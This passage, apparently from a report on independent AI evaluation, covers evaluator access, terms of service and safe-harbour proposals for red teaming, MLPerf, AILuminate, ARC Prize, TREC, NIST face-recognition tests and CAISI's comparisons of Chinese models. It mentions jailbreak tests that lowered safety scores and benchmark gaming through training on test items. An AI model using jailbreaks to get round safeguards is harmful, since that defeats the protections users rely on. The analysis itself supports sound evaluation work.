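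However, an evaluator with more access may be able to publish less of what it sees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to tell readers that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

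Byrne (2026), who chairs a House of Commons committee, soon asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Anthropic declined because the redacted parts could help other developers move faster. On 4 December Byrne asked again, this time for a confidential copy, arguing that commercial secrecy is a reason to withhold something from the public but not from a parliamentary committee. That seems right if the committee can keep the document secure. A similar arrangement could let a second evaluator check the first one's work.

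### Permission

Terms of service can restrict testing even when anyone can buy access to the model. These terms matter most to evaluators who compete with a developer or try to make a model misbehave.

| Company | Relevant terms, as of 2025 | Possible effect on an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customers may not use output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", or bypass rate limits or safety measures | A rival can't train on the answers it collects, and tests of safeguards may break the rules |
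| Anthropic | Business customers may not use its services to build a competing product or train competing models | A rival has to keep test results away from its training data |
| Google Cloud | Customers may publish benchmark results if they give enough detail to repeat the test and let Google test their own products in return | An evaluator has to disclose its method, which is difficult if its questions are secret |

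Ordinary benchmarking of chemistry or coding skills doesn't break the first two rules, and thousands of people do it. Safety testing is riskier. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will help with a weapon has to ask it for that help, and the developer's monitoring software may not distinguish the request from a real attempt. Developers can suspend accounts that break their rules, which can end a study halfway through and may also cut the researcher off from a tool they use for other work.

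In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers for two commitments to people who test their models, including by red teaming (deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail). A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and responsibly report what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect those people's accounts from suspension, perhaps by letting universities or nonprofits vouch for them, or through an independent appeal. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

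The technical part is probably more important in practice, because a developer can suspend an account quickly and often automatically, whereas suing an academic is expensive and embarrassing. It is also harder to design, because the developer would have to exempt some users from its controls. If the vouching organisation is too strict, unknown researchers stay unprotected, but if it is too lax, people who want help with a weapon can apply as researchers.

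There has been some progress since 2024. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to what Longpre and colleagues wanted. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise some outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with fewer safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against those evaluators for testing the models or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research that companies can adopt.

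Progress in the United States has been slower. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption that would have protected this kind of research from the law against bypassing digital locks. It concluded that researchers' problems came mostly from the companies' terms and account controls, which the exemption would not have changed. Developers have run programmes that pay outsiders to attack particular safeguards. These give the people they admit useful protection, but the developer chooses what to test and often requires secrecy.

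Developers have real reasons for their restrictions. Someone who collects millions of answers for a benchmark may look like a competitor copying the model by training on its output. Publishing a way around a safeguard can help criminals until the developer fixes the flaw. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced employee-like access for METR staff, gives similar reasons for not publishing everything: some information could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues add that companies may worry about what evaluators will find, because evidence of wrongdoing can damage their reputations or lead to lawsuits.

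The first reasons justify checking who a tester is, limiting what they can copy, and delaying publication until the developer has had time to fix a flaw. Fear of embarrassment doesn't justify any restriction, but a developer that suspends an account seldom has to say why. The independent appeal that Longpre and colleagues propose would require the developer to give its reason to someone who doesn't work for it.

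## What do industry consortia and prize contests add?

Rival companies can check one another's results if they agree on the rules first. In an industry consortium, the members pay for the benchmark, help write it and compete on it. A prize contest gives the organiser more control, because entrants submit their software and the organiser runs it on questions the entrants have never seen.

### How MLCommons runs a speed test

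MLCommons is a nonprofit consortium best known for MLPerf, a family of benchmarks that measure how fast computers train and run AI models. Chip makers such as Nvidia, Intel and AMD use the results to sell hardware. MLCommons' *Our Members* lists more than 125 members, and academics, individuals and small startups join for free. Its *Get Involved* gives a fee of $90,000 a year, plus $90,000 on joining, for companies with at least 500 employees. The annual fee was $75,000 in 2024, according to its *Join Our Community*.

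A paying company of that size gets a vote, can submit results and can have an employee chair a working group, the committee that designs a benchmark. Organisations on US export-control lists may join but can take part only in open projects. MLCommons reports changes in its membership to the US antitrust authorities. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* explains that this can limit antitrust plaintiffs to actual damages. They normally get three times as much if they win, so the filing makes it safer for competitors to agree on a test.

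To add a task to MLPerf, a working group looks for a model that represents what customers run. Members try to reach consensus and vote if they can't. They then write a reference version of the task and set the quality a system must reach, so nobody can gain speed by producing worse answers.

Each company runs the test on its own machines and uploads the results with its code and logs. For training, the score is the time a system takes to reach the target quality. The company repeats the run, drops the fastest and slowest times, and averages the rest. Five runs of 20, 21, 22, 23 and 34 minutes would give a score of 22 minutes. Companies must use an equivalent model in the closed division but can change it in the open division.

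The companies in a round can then read one another's submissions for several weeks before MLCommons publishes the results. If one company's code skips a calculation step that the rules require, a rival can file an objection, and a committee of submitters decides whether the company has to fix the code, move to the open division or withdraw. MLCommons can also invalidate a result after publication. It owns the MLPerf trademark, so it can require companies that advertise unreviewed scores to label them as unverified.

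Competitors make good reviewers because they know the possible shortcuts and lose sales if a rival uses one undetected. Few academics could check this work as closely, since some of the systems contain thousands of chips. But companies choose which tests to enter and can withdraw a disappointing result before publication. A missing score may mean that a chip was slow or that nobody ran the test, and peer review doesn't help a buyer tell which.

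### AILuminate, a safety test by committee

MLCommons released AILuminate, a benchmark of chatbot safety, in December 2024. It has 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of harm, such as violent crime, child sexual exploitation and self-harm. Developers can practise on half of the prompts, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for the official test. A group of AI models judges whether each answer is unsafe.

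Most of the five grades depend on how a system compares with a reference, which MLCommons made from freely available models. If the reference gave unsafe answers to 2% of the prompts, the grades would work like this:

| Grade | Rule | Unsafe answers in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% unsafe | Under 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1–1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1–3% |
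| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3–6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Over 6% |

A system graded "Good" could give as many as 360 unsafe answers to the 12,000 hidden prompts. The grade means the system is about as safe as ordinary models were, which a hospital or school might not consider good enough.

This design makes it easier for members to agree on a test that none of them fails, because a company only has to match a modest reference. In the first results, though, no system was graded "Excellent", and OpenAI's GPT-4o got only "Good". Still, no large company's product was graded "Poor". The only system with that grade was OLMo, a research model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI.

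MLCommons added a French version of the test in February 2025. In October 2025 it made the test harder by releasing a trial benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Text models' safety scores fell by about 20 percentage points on average under these attacks. Publishing that result suggests the consortium isn't only trying to flatter its members. But members still help decide what counts as a hazard and where each grade begins. Giving some of those votes to hospitals, schools and consumer groups would reduce the conflict of interest.

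### The Frontier Model Forum and the Cyber Index Alliance

The Frontier Model Forum is a looser arrangement that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to share safety practices. Amazon and Meta joined later. It has helped pay for outside research through a fund of more than $10 million, but it doesn't rank its members' models.

The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments describes three jobs an outsider can do: check a developer's work, test the model with different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is an example of the first. The Forum warns that reading documents can't replace hands-on testing, because documents describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

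The report describes what members do or have considered but sets no standards. Developers still decide when to bring in an outside assessor and how deep the assessment goes. The Forum can therefore help developers that want a good assessment, but it does little to make others get one. MLPerf's reviewers can force a company to withdraw a result, while the Forum has no comparable power over a weak safety test.

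Companies in the Cyber Index Alliance contribute tests that someone else runs. Artificial Analysis launched the alliance in September 2026 with Collinear AI, IBM, Nvidia and Vercel. Its index measures how well models find and fix security flaws in software.

Collinear contributed 120 hidden tasks that require a model to find and fix a flaw in a real project without breaking anything else. Vercel's test scores models against flaws that experts have confirmed. A third test, with 131 tasks, comes from researchers at Berkeley. IBM and Nvidia, which also make AI models, advised on scope and methods.

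This is quicker than running a consortium with votes and objections, and it gives an evaluator tests based on real security work. The partners have more influence over the questions than over the scores, because Artificial Analysis runs the models. But Collinear and Vercel know the answers to their own tests, and readers have to trust that neither will share the answers with a developer.

### Why Kaggle hides the final scores

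Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website that Google bought in 2017, usually divides a contest's test data into two parts. A public leaderboard shows entrants' scores on one part throughout the contest. Scores on the other part determine the private leaderboard, which Kaggle reveals at the end and uses to award the prizes.

A team that submits many versions can get a high public score by luck, just as a developer that tests many variants on Arena can. Suppose the public part has 120 puzzles, and a team uploads 100 versions of a system, each with a true solve rate of 20%. The standard error of each score is about 3.7 points, and the best of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors too high. The team's best score would be about 29%, but that version would probably score around 20% on the private puzzles. Real inflation is usually smaller, because versions of one system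 tend to fail on the same puzzles.

The 2025 ARC Prize contest used a variant of this design. Its organiser, the nonprofit ARC Prize, showed live scores on one hidden set and ran the entries on a more closely guarded set only once, after the contest closed. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. A team from Nvidia won with a score of 24%, below the 85% needed for the grand prize.

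Kaggle now also hosts ongoing benchmarks of commercial models. In August 2025 it opened Game Arena, where models play games against each other, and in January 2026 it began letting users create their own benchmarks. Google owns Kaggle, so its own site ranks its models against its rivals'. Google didn't win Game Arena's first chess tournament, in which OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final.

### ARC Prize from 2024 to 2026

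The AI researcher François Chollet created the first ARC puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unstated change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize in 2024 to reward progress on the puzzles.

Individuals, foundations and AI developers fund ARC Prize. In its testing policy, it promises to disclose all donors, give them no access to hidden puzzles and never delay a result for a sponsor. Staff and board members with an interest in a developer must step aside from decisions about that developer. These written rules are stronger than those of most evaluators, and they are needed because Chollet and Knoop also founded an AI company, Ndea. Three outside academics review the policy, but not each result.

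| Contest | Teams | Entries | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 17,789 | 55.5% |
| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 (harder puzzles) | 1,455 | 15,154 | 24.0% |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-2 | 8,466 in both 2026 contests | 98,208 in both 2026 contests | 91.25% |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-3 (games without instructions) | included above | included above | 72.56% |

The 2024 figures come from ARC Prize (2024). The 2026 results, announced on 4 December, come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and Yi-Chia Chen, who led them, won about $450,000 across the contests and a prize for papers. A $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

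ARC Prize winners have to publish their code. In 2024 the team with the best score, MindsAI, chose not to, so first prize went to a team that had scored 53.5%. ARC Prize then tightened the rule by requiring teams to publish their solutions before they learn their official private scores. This keeps them from using their scores to decide whether the prize is worth revealing their methods.

The contest also limits computing power. In 2025 each entry got about $50 worth for 120 puzzles, or roughly 42 cents per puzzle, so a team couldn't win just by spending more on running its system.

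### The o3 result

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that a preview of o3 had scored far above every contest entry on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports 75.7% in a cheaper setup and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing.

The estimated cost of running o3's cheaper setup on ARC-AGI has risen. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that it cost $6,677 on 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the next version, estimates $200 per puzzle for that setup and $20,000 per puzzle for the more expensive one. At $200 each, the 100 puzzles in the hidden set would have cost $20,000, but ARC Prize had presented the cheaper run as staying within a $10,000 limit.

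ARC Prize disclosed at the time that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. Chollet defended this because the set exists for training, and an OpenAI researcher said the puzzles were a tiny part of o3's training data. The result was legitimate under the rules, but nobody had tested a version of o3 that was not trained on the puzzles, so outsiders couldn't tell how much they had raised the score.

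The headline score at launch also came from a model that customers couldn't buy, as did o3's score on FrontierMath. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that the version released in April 2025 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, and under 3% on ARC-AGI-2. At high effort, it often failed to return answers.

### Two sets of rules

o3 could not have entered the Kaggle contest, because entries run without internet access and OpenAI didn't release the model for others to run. ARC Prize had created a separate leaderboard for such systems in 2024.

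| | Prize contest | Leaderboard for commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | A private set that stays off developers' servers | A "semi-private" set sent to developers' APIs |
| Internet access | None | Needed to reach the model |
| Cost of a run | About $50 in 2025 | Up to $10,000 under the written policy |
| Published code | Required for a prize | Not required for the model |
| Who takes part | Any team that follows the rules | Models that ARC Prize selects |

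ARC Prize's contest rewards new methods that others can reuse, while its leaderboard tracks what the best available models can do. ARC Prize asks developers not to keep the semi-private puzzles and replaces the benchmark about once a year, but it acknowledges that some puzzles may leak.

It also checks for overfitting by comparing public and semi-private scores. For an outside team's submission on ARC-AGI-2, the two should be within three percentage points of each other. That limit is too strict for sets this small. If both sets are random samples of 120 puzzles, a system that hasn't overfit and solves half of them would have scores more than three points apart almost two times in three. A wider range, or several sets of puzzles, would catch overfitting with fewer false alarms.

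The $10,000 cap has not held either. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists runs from September 2026 that cost about $17,000 to $48,000, yet its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still states that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000. ARC Prize must have made an exception or forgotten to update its rules, and either way the rules would mislead a small developer about how much its rivals may spend.

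### Which setup is fair?

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in a simple game without instructions. The model has to explore, work out the goal and reach it in few moves. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

In July OpenAI objected to how ARC Prize ran the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a much better result when the model could keep its reasoning and condense older parts of the game's history. ARC Prize replied that one standard setup without developers' special settings makes comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

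ARC Prize now publishes results from both a standard harness and a "provider adapter" that uses each developer's own memory features. The choice changes which model is ahead:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI had a good point, because customers can use those memory features. As with the software test that Scale and Mercor ran differently, a common harness makes the comparison more equal but may be less informative for a buyer. The scores also don't reflect the model alone, since some models may depend on the missing features more than others. GPT-6 Astra's higher-scoring setup also cost less, at $18,817 for 99.9% compared with $26,098 for 62.7%.

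Publishing both scores is the right solution, but it works only if people distinguish between them. ARC Prize's *Results* has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, which appears to show each model's better score. News reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admits that it made this mistake.

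### What the prize money buys

ARC Prize's nearly $1 million in prizes in 2026 drew 98,208 entries, or about $10 per entry, and 708 papers, up from 90 the year before. No company could hire that many researchers at that price. The contest got this much work for the money only because most entrants were unpaid. The winning systems run offline and their code is public, so others can repeat the results and build on them.

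The equal computing limit applies only when the organiser runs the entries. Nvidia's winning team in 2025 had generated extra training puzzles beforehand, and a rich team can generate many more than a student can. Teams also build on models that large companies have paid to train. One of the mid-contest winners that ARC Prize announced in 2026 started from a template using OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Small teams can still do well. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, above the previous year's winning score.

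As with other private tests, entrants have to trust whoever keeps the hidden questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes that test writers publish a digital fingerprint of every question and answer before the test, then reveal a random sample afterwards. If somebody had changed a question, its fingerprint would no longer match. This would prove that the organiser hadn't altered the test, but not that the questions were good or that nobody had leaked them.

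Contests also provide little information about the products most people use. Chen's system solved 91.25% of a set of grid puzzles, but an employer looking for an AI assistant can't buy that system or use its score to choose between assistants. The leading commercial models can't enter unless their developers release them, and Kaggle's offline rule would exclude many of the tools that make them useful.

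## What do governments and state-linked institutes build, in China and elsewhere?

Only 0.4% of the people who wrote the benchmarks that developers advertised in 2025 worked for governments, but governments have run shared tests of software for decades. Some of the oldest come from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST doesn't sell AI, so it has no model of its own to favour.

### TREC

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) has compared search software every year since 1992. Before it began, the largest collection researchers commonly used had about 12,000 documents. The first TREC supplied about 750,000 (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010, *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*). The defence research agency DARPA had paid for the collection, and Donna Harman, a NIST researcher, persuaded the agency to let others use the data.

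NIST's *TREC Lingo* explains the procedure. Teams from universities and companies get the documents and some practice queries, and spend a few months building their systems. The organisers release the real queries only two or three weeks before the deadline. Each team returns a ranked list of documents for each query, and the organisers pool every team's top results. Human assessors then mark which pooled documents are relevant.

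Most of the answer key therefore doesn't exist until the teams submit their results, so nobody can leak it beforehand. But assessors may never see a relevant document that no system ranked highly. If a better system finds that document years later, the old answer key may wrongly count it as a mistake.

Entry is free and there is no prize. NIST ranks the systems but declares no winner, and it bans participants from using the results in advertising. It also publishes every result under the name of the organisation that submitted it, according to NIST's *Call for Participation* (2026). AI developers, by contrast, can leave bad scores out of their product announcements.

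TREC's 2009 legal test helped change how lawyers work. In American lawsuits, each side has to give the other the relevant documents it holds, and lawyers traditionally read through them by hand. The test used 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. Grossman and Cormack compared five computer-assisted reviews from the test with human reviewers' decisions on the same requests.

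| Review method | Recall (share of relevant documents found) | Precision (share of selected documents that were relevant) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-assisted | 76.7% | 84.7% |
| Human reviewers | 59.3% | 31.7% |

At these rates, if 1,000 documents were relevant, the computer-assisted method would select about 906 documents, of which 767 would be relevant. The human reviewers would select about 1,870, of which 593 would be relevant. The computer-assisted teams read an average of 1.9% of the collection.

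The difference in precision was highly statistically significant, but the difference in recall was not significant. Cormack also had a stake in the result, because his team at the University of Waterloo had done four of the five computer-assisted reviews. Using NIST's data and assessors made the comparison more credible than if Waterloo had also run the test.

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (Peck, 2012), a federal magistrate judge in New York approved computer-assisted review in a discrimination case with about three million electronic documents. The ruling describes itself as apparently the first of its kind. At the defendant's estimate of $5 per document, reviewing them all would have cost about $15 million. Grossman and Cormack, in *Selected Court Citations*, quote the passage of the ruling that cites their comparison. TREC only partly explains the approval, since Peck had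 already argued for the method in a 2011 article and both sides had accepted its use in principle.

TREC cost about $29 million between 1991 and 2009, or roughly $1.5 million a year. Rowe and colleagues estimate that each dollar produced $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits. NIST commissioned the study, and the estimate is based on what researchers said TREC was worth to them. Almost all of the 93 American respondents had used its data, so they had reason to be generous. According to the study, Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, said TREC had less influence on web search from the early 2000s because its collections were much smaller than those of search companies.

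### Face recognition

NIST's face recognition tests, in which the agency runs companies' software on secret images, are also free to enter. NIST says it tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images for a 2019 study. It reports that, when comparing two photos, many algorithms wrongly matched different people more often if they were Asian or African American than if they were white, often by a factor of 10 to 100.

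An overall error rate can hide such a gap. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 pairs of strangers from one group and 1 in 1,000 from another. If nearly all the test images come from the first group, the algorithm will look excellent, but a police force that uses it on the second group will get false matches 100 times as often as it would on the first.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now reports this problem for each algorithm by name. It lists the highest and lowest false-match rates across groups defined by age, sex and region of birth, and the ratio between them. Buyers can use this to choose an algorithm with a smaller gap, and developers can see whether a new version has reduced it.

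NIST's face recognition tests are also some evidence that a government can evaluate foreign companies fairly. The Chinese company Yitu ranked first in them in 2017 and 2018. In 2019 the US government put Yitu on an export blacklist over the use of its technology for surveillance in Xinjiang, not over its accuracy.

### The US government tests Chinese models

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, compares Chinese models with American ones and writes guidance for other evaluators. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), it concluded that the leading Chinese model it had tested was about eight months behind the best American models.

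| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
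| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CAISI combined such results with a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each model *i* an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The chance of success is then:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

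According to DeepSeek's own report, V4 matched American models only about two months old. The disagreement depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek matched or beat Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests and trailed badly on hacking, PortBench and the grid puzzles. CAISI weights five areas equally, and hacking and grid puzzles each make up a whole area. Together with PortBench, they would carry half the weight if the index used only these nine tests. The trend chart behind the eight-month figure uses 16 tests, so its weights may differ.

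CAISI built two of the three tests on which DeepSeek did worst, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the challenges. These are reasons to treat the eight-month figure as rough. But DeepSeek's benchmarks were public, and its models may have trained on similar questions, so PortBench may well be the fairer test.

CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, used the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. It gave models the same harness and the same limits on how much text they could use. It also reported that DeepSeek was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven tests.

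Choosing the tests in advance prevents CAISI from dropping an inconvenient result, but CAISI could still choose areas in which earlier Chinese models were known to be weak. Publishing the results with several weightings would show how much the choice of areas affects them.

### Is CAISI neutral?

Critics have objected more to how the US government presents the results than to the scores. In 2025, NIST announced the government's first comparison under the title *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who oversees NIST, used the announcement to say that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Eric Hartford, who develops open models, replied that the evaluation had found no malicious code or hidden transfer of data, and that people can run DeepSeek's models on their own computers.

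CAISI also measures censorship. A December 2025 evaluation gives each model a "CCP alignment score", which NIST (2025) defines as the average percentage of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that the model agrees with. This is useful, especially for a newspaper or a school, but CAISI seems to have published no similar score for how closely American models follow the US government's positions, so the test can detect political bias only toward the CCP.

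In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested the cyber skills of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether it can build a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. The American models were unnamed, which makes the comparison hard to check. Involving a second institute makes a careless error less likely, but it doesn't establish that the assessment was neutral, because Britain is a close American ally.

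In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argued that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and recommended building an American alternative to China's open models. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese translation with a critical preface, presents the proposal as a product of confrontational thinking that serves American interests. A more practical objection is that three days is enough time to run existing tests but not to investigate surprising results.

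### Guidance on method

CAISI's guidance is less controversial than its rankings. Its draft on benchmark practice was open for public comment until 31 March 2026. NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments, so readers can't easily tell whether large developers influenced the final text.

In a companion document on statistics, NIST analysed 22 AI models on three benchmarks with generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the AI models' abilities and the questions' difficulty together. The method helps to separate a model's score on a particular set of questions, such as 80% on 200 questions, from its score on all the similar questions somebody could have asked, which remains uncertain. People often confuse the two. NIST found that its method often measures this uncertainty more precisely than common techniques do.

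In July 2026 NIST also began its voluntary programme of tests on unseen data. NIST says the first tasks involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. An organisation can supply its own data, and NIST will test volunteers' models on it and publish the results. This could give a genetics laboratory a fair comparison without having to build its own benchmark. But NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* says the first phase will accept only "a very limited number" of extra tests and models.

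### DARPA, Europe and under-served languages

DARPA builds tests to encourage technology that the US military might want. Its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, offered $29.5 million in prizes for systems that find and repair software flaws. In the final, the teams' systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA could pay for a contest of this size because it wanted the resulting software, whereas TREC mainly offers researchers data and a fair comparison.

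The European Union pays for testing facilities as well as benchmarks. One facility, TEF-Health, helps companies test medical AI and robots in hospitals and laboratories. The EU and national governments jointly fund its budget of about €60 million over five years. Research groups in Europe also run CLEF, an evaluation series similar to TREC. CLEF has held campaigns since 2000, according to its *Call for Papers*.

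Public money is especially useful for languages that are less profitable for AI developers. AI Singapore, a national programme, built SEA-HELM to test models in Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. The benchmark is part of a S$70 million (about US$52 million) government effort, though there seems to be no separate figure for its share. The same effort funds a family of models called SEA-LION, so AI Singapore ranks its own models against other developers', much as OpenAI does with HealthBench. Japan has supported tests in East Asian languages for longer, through its NTCIR series, which began in 1999 and has 14 tasks in its current round (Ruiz-Dolz, 2026, *NTCIR-19 2nd Call for Participation*).

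*The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks* (Deshmukh, 2026) calls for "evaluation sovereignty", a country's ability to design and check tests that reflect its own languages, laws and social risks. Western fairness tests, for example, often miss stereotypes about caste in India. This is a good reason to fund local tests, but a national test can also reward a government's preferred opinions.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tries to make national results comparable. In a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. A later exercise covered two models and ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. In that exercise, safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and people who spoke the language needed to check the automatic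 graders' work.

The network's common guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover how to build a test or interpret its results, and it leaves the special problems of testing AI agents to other documents. China does not belong to the network, so the two governments whose companies build most of the leading models have no shared exercise through the network.

### China's state-backed laboratories

Two of China's best-known evaluators are public laboratories that also build AI models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a nonprofit that opened in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the Beijing city government. It launched its evaluation platform, FlagEval, in 2023, and projects from the science and industry ministries have supported it.

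FlagEval ranks foreign models alongside Chinese ones. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro took the first two places on language questions with fixed answers. When people judged the quality of answers in Chinese, ByteDance's Doubao and Baidu's ERNIE came first and second, with OpenAI's o1-preview third. A simpler explanation for the difference is that ByteDance and Baidu had worked harder on Chinese, though it could also reflect a preference for domestic companies.

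BAAI tested models' safety and values in May 2024 but left those scores out of its overall language ranking because Chinese and foreign models differ on them. If it had included them, a model could have moved up by giving the political answers that Chinese regulators prefer.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, backed by the Shanghai city government, runs OpenCompass, which includes a free evaluation harness and public rankings. When the laboratory released a new version in January 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo came first with only 61.8 points out of 100. Developers use the rankings in their publicity. For example, the Chinese team behind MiniCPM-V 2.6, a small model for images and text, advertised the model's average score of 65.2 across eight OpenCompass tests and compared it with well-known American models.

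BAAI has developed the Aquila and Emu models, and the Shanghai laboratory develops the InternLM family. Because both are publicly funded, they have less need than a company to sell a model, but researchers who want their laboratory's model to do well have a conflict of interest even if they get no bonus for it.

American restrictions also make it harder for these laboratories to test the best foreign models. OpenAI has blocked API traffic from mainland China since July 2024, and Anthropic tightened its rules against Chinese-controlled customers in September 2025. The US government put BAAI on its export blacklist in March 2025. A Chinese evaluator that reaches an American model through a reseller may not be sure which version it is testing. CAISI, by contrast, could download DeepSeek V4 and run it on its own computers.

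### Certificates, universities and a private ranking

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under the industry ministry. It helps write technical standards, and it tests whether companies' products meet them. Companies apply for these assessments and advertise the certificates they get. CAICT also runs a benchmark system called Fangsheng, which covers general abilities and uses in particular industries, and it has tested Chinese and foreign models.

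Unlike a ranking, a certificate shows that a product met a standard on a certain date, but not whether it was better than another product. CAICT also has an interest in making the standards it helps write popular, since more standards can create more testing work. A separate testing body would reduce this conflict, though it might understand the standards less well.

Universities built many of the early Chinese-language tests. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University and the University of Edinburgh released C-Eval in 2023. It has 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, from school level to professional exams. Its builders took many questions from mock exams in document files, which were less likely than ordinary web pages to be in training data, and kept the answers to the test questions private. GPT-4 scored 68.7% at launch and was the only model above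 60%.

Within months, several Chinese models ranked above GPT-4 on the C-Eval leaderboard. Some of this progress was probably real, but companies could download the test questions and, as with the physics test CritPt, pay people to answer them.

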